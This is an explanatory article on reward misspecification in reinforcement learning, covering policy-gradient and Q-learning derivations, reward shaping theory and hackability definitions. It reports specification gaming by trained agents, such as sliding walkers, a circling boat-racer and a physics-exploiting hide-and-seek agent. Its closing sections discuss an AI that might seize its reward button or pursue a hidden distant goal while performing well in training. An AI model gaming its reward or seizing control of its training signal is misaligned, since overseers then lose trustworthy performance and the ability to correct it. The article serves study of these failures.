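# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning and the safeguards engineered by hand

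## Rewards, returns and the designer's intent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, receives a number called a reward after each action and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Usually a person writes the rule that produces the reward. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that rule and what the person wanted. Training uses only the rule, so where the two differ the agent improves at the wrong thing. Most well-known examples come from simulated robots and video games, where the results are harmless and often funny. But engineers have also used reinforcement learning to control plasma in fusion reactors, a setting where Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say a mismatch becomes alarming in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine behaviour.

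### A robot that earns reward for speed

HalfCheetah is a standard practice task in which a simulated two-legged robot must learn to run, moving only forward or backward in a vertical plane. According to *Half Cheetah*, the task's manual page in the public library Gymnasium, the body has nine parts and eight joints, and the agent can drive six of the joints. Every 0.05 seconds, the agent reads the *state*, a description of the current situation made up of one height, seven angles and nine velocities. By default, these 17 numbers leave out the robot's position along the track. The agent then issues an *action*, which consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1.

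The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the policy gives probabilities, the robot moves a little differently each time, and training can compare the better movements with the worse ones. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, even if the robot lands on its head.

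The reward at each step is

$$r = v - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the six torques. Moving backward makes $v$ negative. Full torque at every joint costs 0.6, so for a fast robot effort is a small correction.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that held 5 metres per second at full torque would collect 4.4 per step and 4,400 in all. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by powers of a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

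$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, for this robot) counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing, so lunging forward violently and falling may score higher than starting to run carefully.

The formula contains no term for posture, so a cheetah that slides along on its back at 5 metres per second earns exactly as much as one that runs at that speed with the same torques. Whether sliding counts as running depends on what the designer intended, which training cannot settle. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), which uses the same robot to test a method of planning actions, rewards forward speed and penalises a low torso, flipping over and effort. The first two penalties cover requirements that were only implied by the word "running".

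### Why designers seldom reward the goal itself

A *sparse* reward is given only for success. In the robot-arm tasks of *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the sparse version gives one point for reaching a goal state and zero for every other move. Such a reward seems safer, but an agent early in training hardly ever earns the point.

In a toy task from *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), the agent starts with a row of $k$ zeros and has to reach a random target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, in at most $k+1$ moves. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when high returns follow them, masters the task with 8 bits (256 patterns) but does no better than chance with 16 bits (65,536 patterns). In the 16-bit version, an untrained agent passes through at most 18 patterns per episode, so on average it reaches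 the target less than once in 3,600 episodes.

"Sparse" can mean that few behaviours earn reward, or that the reward arrives late, after a long sequence of actions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two by solving a small mathematical model in which an agent picks a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. In the simplest version, the squared error shrinks at a relative rate proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, in units of the target's effective width. An agent six widths away therefore progresses about nine million times more slowly than an agent two widths away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, while the number of time steps hardly matters by comparison. Late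 reward only adds a phase in which an agent that already hits the target straightens its path.

In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a testbed, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, a feat called Ascension. Software can detect Ascension easily, but as Dharna and colleagues explain, it is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Instead, researchers commonly train on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends.

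The score is a *dense* reward, one that gives credit along the way. HalfCheetah's speed reward is also dense; a sparse version would give a single point at a finish line. For a simulated kitchen robot, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses two distances, from the gripper to the object's handle and from the object to its destination, each with a minus sign so that the reward rises as the distance shrinks. Adding intermediate rewards like these to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a designer has to take care to use that form.

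Dense rewards have their own drawbacks. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance-based rewards may bias the policy toward inferior strategies or create artificial local optima, which are behaviours that outperform any small variation of them but fall well short of the best. For example, a robot arm rewarded for moving closer to a cup behind a pane of glass can get stuck against the glass. In long robot-arm tasks, *AtomicRL* (2026) found that detailed step-by-step rewards sped up early learning, but with one of its two training algorithms, coarser rewards for finishing subtasks gave better results. It attributes this to the extra rewards diluting the signal for success later in training, and proposes fading them out as training goes on.

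Some tasks can be learned without a dense stand-in reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a method that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up. With it, a robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects from rewards given only for success, while the same algorithm failed without it. The method works when any outcome could have been the goal, which is true of moving a block to a spot on a table but much less true of running well.

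### The written reward and the true reward

The *written reward*, which much of the literature calls the proxy reward, is the function that designers code and use in training. The *true reward* measures what the designer wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the true reward as unobtainable in practice, something that hand-made formulas and human feedback only approximate.

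*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward misspecification* as occurring whenever the written reward fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective gives. Doubling every reward in HalfCheetah would therefore not make the reward misspecified, because the returns would change but the ranking of policies would not. But suppose one policy runs upright at 4 metres per second and another slides on its back at 5, with equal effort. The slider ranks higher under the written reward, even though a designer who wants a running gait would rank the runner higher.

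*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when training finds a policy, such as the slider, that gains written reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. If no run discovers sliding, the reward is still misspecified, but nobody notices. Formal definitions disagree about whether training must find the fault. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* says hacking occurs if the written reward greatly exceeds the true one for some state and action. Taken literally, that covers faults no policy reaches. It also covers a large constant added to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* instead uses the term when optimisation shifts behaviour toward high written reward while the true reward gets worse, which is closer to what engineers complain about.

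### Three failures that look alike

A designer who finds the cheetah on its back after a night of training cannot tell from the video what went wrong.

The reward may be at fault. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The game worked as its makers intended and the agents earned their scores, but the score was a poor substitute for progress toward Ascension. Similarly, a well-known boat-racing agent circled for points and never finished the race.

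The environment may also allow a way to earn reward that nobody intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated walker that exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In a hide-and-seek experiment in Dharna and colleagues' collection, the seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders, which was sensible, but they learned to ride on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground.

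The remaining possibility is that the reward is sound but the learner gets stuck in a poor habit. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes how this happens in robots that are rewarded for moving forward fast and penalized for falling and for heavy use of the motors. Early on, the robot cannot get far without falling, so staying put or diving slowly forward looks like the best available choice. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022), which trains a robot's body design and its controller together, reports the same problem with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, on a slope. In seven of eight runs, Ant just balanced on the slope and earned very little reward, but the eighth run beat all but one of the competing methods' runs.

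That eighth run makes the diagnosis possible because it provides an example of the behaviour the designer wanted. If that behaviour earns more of the reward as written than the behaviour training produced, the learner is stuck. If it earns less, the fault lies in the reward or the environment. Designers often have no such example to check. Seeing which change fixes the problem is a less reliable way to find the cause, because changing the reward can fix a failure of learning. Halving Ant's reward for staying upright, only during training, got all eight runs unstuck, and they then beat the competing methods on the original reward, though those methods might also have gained from the same change.

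The line between reward and environment is less clear. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they use one name for faults in either. Dharna and colleagues separate the two because a flawed reward needs new scoring, while a flawed environment needs bug fixes or rules that the designer had left implicit, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, a walking humanoid's episodes normally end when its torso drops too low. Researchers searching for unusual gaits removed this cut-off, and the robot fell over and glided along on its hips, its feet barely touching the ground. The missing rule could equally have been a penalty in the reward.

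Goal misgeneralisation also resembles reward misspecification. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a definition in which a policy acts as if it were competently pursuing some goal but scores low on the true reward. This can happen even when the written reward was right, if the policy meets situations unlike those it trained on.

### What designers add by hand

Designers use three kinds of safeguards. The first stabilises learning, for instance by subtracting a reference value called a baseline from the return so that lucky and unlucky episodes disturb the policy less. The second restricts actions by capping forces, setting a separate limit on some cost or ending the episode when the robot falls. The third corrects the reward by adding, removing or reweighting terms until the robot behaves as intended.

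A safeguard against one failure can be useless against another, or even make it worse. Steadier learning helps a stuck Ant, but it doesn't fix a reward that is higher for sliding than for running. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof holds in every case that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions can be restrictive. Vastola and Rajan's model has a linear policy, a small learning rate and separate parameters for every time step, which they call unrealistic. They also prove that the slowdown drops from exponential to polynomial when conditions vary widely between episodes. A proof may also answer a narrower question than the designer's. Theorists call a written reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but as *A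 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes, this does not establish whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

Reported cases show that reward misspecification can happen. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented first-hand, and Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by 2020. These counts don't show how often it happens, because researchers write up the runs that surprised them and nobody has counted the rest.

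Controlled experiments can measure the size of an effect and identify its cause. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between written and true reward into a small simulated cleaning task, so researchers can measure exactly how a constraint affects that gap. But the experimenter chose the gap, and an unplanned fault may respond differently. The number of runs also matters, because a researcher who had run Ant once and been lucky would have seen no problem.

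Surveys show what a field considers normal practice, but they are weaker evidence that a particular claim is true. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, for example, cites a single source for its warning about distance-based rewards. Published reward formulas and code show what engineers wrote, such as HalfCheetah's weight of 0.1 on effort. Determining whether 0.1 is a good weight, or whether *FlowOpt Policy* needed its penalty for flipping, requires comparing results with and without the term.

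## Why training follows only the reward as written

A simulated cheetah that has learned to slide on its back keeps sliding, however long training lasts, unless it happens to find a behavior that earns more reward. The cause is the rule that updates the policy after each batch of attempts. For policy-gradient methods, that rule follows in a few lines from the chain rule and the derivative of a logarithm.

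### From average return to an update

A neural-network policy contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, written together as $\theta$. They determine $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return varies from one episode to the next even when $\theta$ stays fixed, so training tries to raise the average, or *expected return*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

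Here $\tau$ is a *trajectory*, the full record of states and actions in one episode. $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the probability of that trajectory and $R(\tau)$ is its return. (For continuous actions such as torques, an integral replaces the sum.)

The *gradient* $\nabla J$ is the list of slopes of $J$, one for each parameter, and a small step along it raises $J$. But the probability of a trajectory depends on the physics of the robot and the floor, and the learner has no formula for either. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course shows how to estimate the gradient without these formulas.

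The return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$. Once the robot has made its moves, the reward code fixes the score. Only the probabilities change with $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so by the chain rule $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, which rearranges to $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. Putting this in gives

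$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla \log P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

This is again an average over trajectories, so the learner can estimate it by running the robot many times and averaging the results.

The physics drops out at the next step. A trajectory's probability is a product: the chance of the starting state, then for each time step the policy's chance of picking the action and the environment's chance of producing the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain $\theta$. The rest have zero gradient, which leaves

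$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over trajectories. Physics still determines which trajectories occur, but the learner only has to experience them.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. In the simplest version, the learner finishes an episode and then changes its parameters by

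$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Williams proved that the average of these changes is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient. He also allowed a baseline, which leaves that average alone and usually makes learning faster.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the learner can drop those from the multiplier. In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general form now known as the policy gradient theorem:

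$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits $s$. Changing the policy also changes which states the robot visits, but the formula needs no term for that effect, so it is practical to estimate the gradient from experience.

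In every version, reward appears only as a number that multiplies the update. If an engineer replaced the reward code with a lookup table holding the same numbers, training would not change. The formula does not include the task's name, the comments in the code or the designer's disappointment with the video. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course slides from 2026, compares the rule to imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations. The two formulas match, except that under this rule the policy copies its own past attempts, each weighted by its reward.

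The usual measures of progress don't reveal a bad reward either. Software often implements the update by minimising a "loss", but OpenAI warns that the loss does not measure performance and can fall without limit while the policy gets worse. It recommends watching the average return instead, which helps engineers spot a failure to learn. But the average return is also calculated from the written reward, so it rises even when a simulated cheetah learns to slide instead of running.

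### A step or a fall

In an example from Stanford's slides, a simulated humanoid is supposed to learn to walk and is rewarded for its forward velocity. In five early attempts, it falls backward, falls forward, stands still, takes a small step forward before falling backward, and takes a large step back followed by a small one forward. The gradient shifts its behavior toward falling forward rather than stepping.

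A version with a single decision makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the robot either takes a small step, for a reward of 0.3, or falls forward, for a reward of 1.0 because its body travels further. One parameter $\theta$ expresses the preference for falling, and the probability of a fall is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the odds are even. The expected return is

$$J = 1.0\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.7\,p$$

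The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\times 0.7 = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.175$$

The gradient is positive, so training makes falling more likely. With a learning rate of 1, one exact update raises the probability from 50 percent to about 54 percent, and after 19 updates it is above 90 percent.

A real learner doesn't have the exact gradient, so it has to work from samples. For a two-way choice like this one, Williams showed that the update is $\alpha\, r\,(y-p)$, with $y = 1$ if the robot fell and $y = 0$ if it stepped. At even odds and a learning rate of 1, a fall changes the preference by $1.0 \times 0.5 = +0.5$ and a step changes it by $0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.15$. Each happens half the time, so the average change is 0.175, the same as the exact gradient.

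The designer can fix this by penalizing falls, but the penalty must exceed the break-even value of 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the fall's reward to 0.5, which is still more than the step earns, so the gradient shrinks to 0.05 but stays positive, and the robot still learns to fall. A penalty of 1.0 reduces the fall's reward to zero, the gradient becomes −0.075, and the robot learns to step.

### Methods that estimate values

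Many algorithms do not follow a policy gradient at all. They estimate how much return each action will bring and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Their target is $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

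In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state, $s'$. The best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, starts with arbitrary estimates of these values. After each move, it uses the reward it just received to shift one estimate part of the way toward the right-hand side of the equation. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) notes that variants of Q-learning have produced some famous results, including a network that played Atari games at a superhuman level.

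Here too, the only information about the task's purpose is $r$. Suppose that the falling robot's episode ends when it falls, while a step leaves it standing and able to choose again. Falling earns 1.0 and a step earns 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best plan that begins with a step is to step once and then fall, which is worth $0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.8$, so the robot should fall at once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping forever is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3.0$, so the robot should walk. The best choice changes from falling to walking at $\gamma = 0.7$. The designer wanted a walking robot in both cases, but the best behaviour depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode, all of which the designer wrote down.

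Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that the estimates can still move any distance. This guarantee concerns only the written reward, so when $\gamma = 0.5$, the robot is guaranteed to learn to fall.

The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Neural networks share parameters between states, so the guarantee does not carry over. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier results in which Q-learning with simple approximations failed to settle on any policy, even in simple problems. One cause is that a tiny change in an estimate can switch which action looks best.

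### What training can miss

Training does not always find the policy with the highest return under the reward as written, because a gradient describes only how the return changes near the current parameters. Sutton and colleagues proved that one version of their method converges, but only to a local optimum. Ant reached a local optimum when it balanced on its slope.

Chance also affects which action a learner settles on. Williams discusses a two-action learner, with rewards of 0 or 1, that always ends up choosing a single action. Each update moves it toward the better action on average, but there is always some probability that it settles on the worse one. He compares this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can end at the left barrier even if it drifts to the right. The same can happen in the step-or-fall example. At even odds, every sampled step lowers the preference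 for falling by 0.15, although steps earn less than falls. After a chance streak of steps, the robot seldom falls, so it seldom gets the larger update that would correct the preference. Chance could therefore produce a robot that walks even though the written reward favors falling, and the designer would probably conclude that the reward was fine.

Training also cannot reinforce what the agent never tries. If the robot falls only once in a hundred attempts, the gradient is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.7$, or about 0.007, 25 times weaker than if it fell half the time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay mainly about language models, argues that many current systems probably finish training without some forms of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never came across them.

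Some rewards are much harder to optimize than others. In early experiments with REINFORCE, Williams often had to choose the reward function carefully to get a solution, because some of the more obvious choices had severe "false maxima".

### The missing discount factor

There is a further complication, which concerns whether the standard update really climbs the objective that papers say it climbs. When later rewards count less, the correct gradient is

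$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Discounting appears twice, inside $Q_\gamma$ and as the factor $\gamma^t$ in front. Most practical algorithms drop the $\gamma^t$ factor. Keeping it would give late experience almost no weight. In a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step would count about 1/23,000 as much as the first.

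Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any function. They tested it with a standard fact of calculus. For any smooth function, the slope in one direction changes along a second direction at the same rate as the slope in the second direction changes along the first.

Their example has two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to continue or stop, for no reward, and if it continues it chooses between a reward of 1 and nothing. Each decision has its own preference parameter, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that set the odds of a fall. The shortened update changes the two preferences in proportion to

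$$\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

The two cross-rates are $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$. They differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so no objective has these slopes.

This matters because the update can lead to the worst policy available, as another of their examples shows. An agent must use the same odds in every state, choosing A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The first choice gives +1 for A and −1 for B. The second gives −2 for A, followed by a reward of 100, and +2 for B, followed by a loss of 100. Always choosing A earns 99 in all, and always choosing B earns −99. With $\gamma = 0$, the first choice pushes the preference for A up by $2p(1-p)$ and the second pushes it down by $4p(1-p)$. The agent therefore drifts toward always choosing B, which is the worst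 policy whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. The shortened update gives the second choice full weight but leaves out the reward or loss of 100 that follows. The correct discounted gradient would have given that choice no weight, and the undiscounted one would have included the 100.

Nobody trains robots with $\gamma = 0$, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or above when tasks are long. They checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight leave out the $\gamma^t$ factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers points out the omission.

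A revision of October 2026 sets out the limits of the result more carefully. The result covers the plain update, summed over an episode and computed from the current policy's behaviour. It does not directly cover methods that reuse old experience, or PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that improve a stand-in objective on a fixed batch of data. Nota and Thomas also acknowledge that algorithms without the factor have worked well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests a more favourable view of the shortened update, as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

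For many algorithms, then, "training raises the written return" is a good approximation but not a theorem. The error does not bring training closer to the designer's intent, because every quantity in the shortened formula still comes from the same reward code. It also does not affect the step-or-fall calculation, because that episode has only one decision and the missing factor equals 1.

### Does the trained policy want reward?

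In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his view, training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, though people often describe trained agents that way.

He is clearly right about simple robots. The reward is not one of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, so an engineer could delete the reward code after training and the robot would keep sliding exactly as before.

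Turner is mainly concerned with more capable systems. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the AI later worked out what the button does, it could seize it. Turner sees no reason to expect this, because training has strengthened decisions about trash and none about buttons. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

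Convergence proofs like Watkins and Dayan's seem to count against Turner, since a learner that reaches the best policy for its reward would seize the button if that earned more reward. He replies that such proofs require the learner to try every action, and a real machine that did so would soon destroy itself. A second objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

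The most direct objection to the argument is that it covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, credits the writer Gwern with the view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Planning systems are the clearest case. A robot that predicts the reward of a step and of a fall, compares 0.3 with 1.0 and picks the larger is aiming directly at reward. Q-learning comes close, since it acts on explicit predictions of future reward. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had already acknowledged that training on a wide variety of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because the tasks have reward in common, and that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models.

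*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that a motivation gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. That motivation could be a desire for reward, a patchwork of habits that each earn reward in their own setting, or a distant goal that the system thinks it can serve by performing well for now. The reward alone does not determine which one develops. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a natural outcome because the goal is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, but adds that several similar goals share those advantages. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that systems with almost identical behaviour in training can behave very differently in use, depending on what motivated them.

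The falling robot doesn't need to want reward, or anything else. It falls because falling earned more reward and the update made falling more likely. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes this kind of failure, where training reinforces undesired behaviour that scores well, from cases where a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. Turner's argument doesn't rule out the first kind. *The behavioral selection model* says about such failures that if disobeying instructions can earn more than following them, training pushes against the motivation that the developer intended.

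So training does select policies for the written reward, in the sense that it tends to favour the higher-reward behaviours among those the agent tries, though it doesn't guarantee the maximum. Robot designers should be cautious about one of Turner's conclusions, that people can stop worrying about finding objectives that would be safe to maximise because training won't produce a maximiser. Even if he is right about that, designers still have to check which behaviours the reward strengthens, since a reward of 1.0 for falling and 0.3 for stepping would be a bad training schedule, which is how Turner describes reward.

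## What theory says about imperfect rewards

A theorem from 1999 identifies the form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. But it doesn't address whether the original reward is right, and that reward is usually only a proxy for the intended goal. Later results, mostly from the 2020s, concern when optimising a proxy does harm.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal and lost none on the rest.

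Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always do better by making one more round trip before it finishes. With discounting, the best behavior depends on $\gamma$. At 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever is worth about 51, which is less than going to the goal, but above roughly 0.995 shuttling is worth more.

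Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move away from the goal fixes this. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

### Additions that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher in more promising states. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

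$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After $T$ steps, what remains is

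$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term goes to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start state then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies does not change.

The same result follows from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides shows that the new action values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. All action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

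Loops can earn shaping reward. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that stands still 10 metres away collects $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step, for a discounted total of 10. A robot that drives to the goal and stays there collects the same total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains that single moves around a loop may earn reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

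The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an addition does not have the potential-based form, then for some environment and some original reward, no policy that is best under the new reward was best under the original one. This need not happen in every environment, so a designer who knows a lot about one particular robot might safely use such an addition.

### Where the shaping guarantee stops

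Real training episodes end, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ matters. The usual remedy, stated in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Without discounting, the standard proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

HalfCheetah shows how much the leftover term can matter. If the potential is the robot's position along the track divided by the 0.05 seconds between steps, and $\gamma = 1$, the shaping reward at each step equals the task's speed reward, which is distance covered divided by time. Over 1,000 steps, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so the whole incentive to run comes from the leftover term. If the designer set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, speed would have no effect on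 the return.

*PhysEDA* (2026), a method for designing electronic circuits, overlooks this condition. It proves the telescoping sum for a finite episode and concludes that shaping preserves the best policy for any potential. But the term left over from the sum depends on the final layout, so the conclusion follows only if all final layouts have the same potential.

The theorem also doesn't help when the original reward is bad. If that reward ranks a sliding cheetah above a running one, the ranking stays the same after any amount of potential-based shaping.

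Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and how much it helps depends on how good the guess is. The ideal guess is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for training. For a grid in which moves succeed 80 percent of the time, Klassen's slides approximate these values with minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a policy-gradient method, the shaping adds only a constant to the expected return, so it would not change the exact gradient. It could therefore help a robot like Ant off its slope only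 by changing the gradient estimates computed from samples.

Researchers have tried to extend the theorem to more kinds of advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that potentials can safely vary with time, and that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward into potential-based form. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can still change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

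### How wrong can a reward be and still be safe?

Suppose the original reward is wrong, but only because it leaves out some detail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated whether such a proxy could be safe to optimise by any method, however far the optimisation goes. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

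$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising one return can never lower the other. Ties are allowed, so a reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to anything, though it is useless for training.

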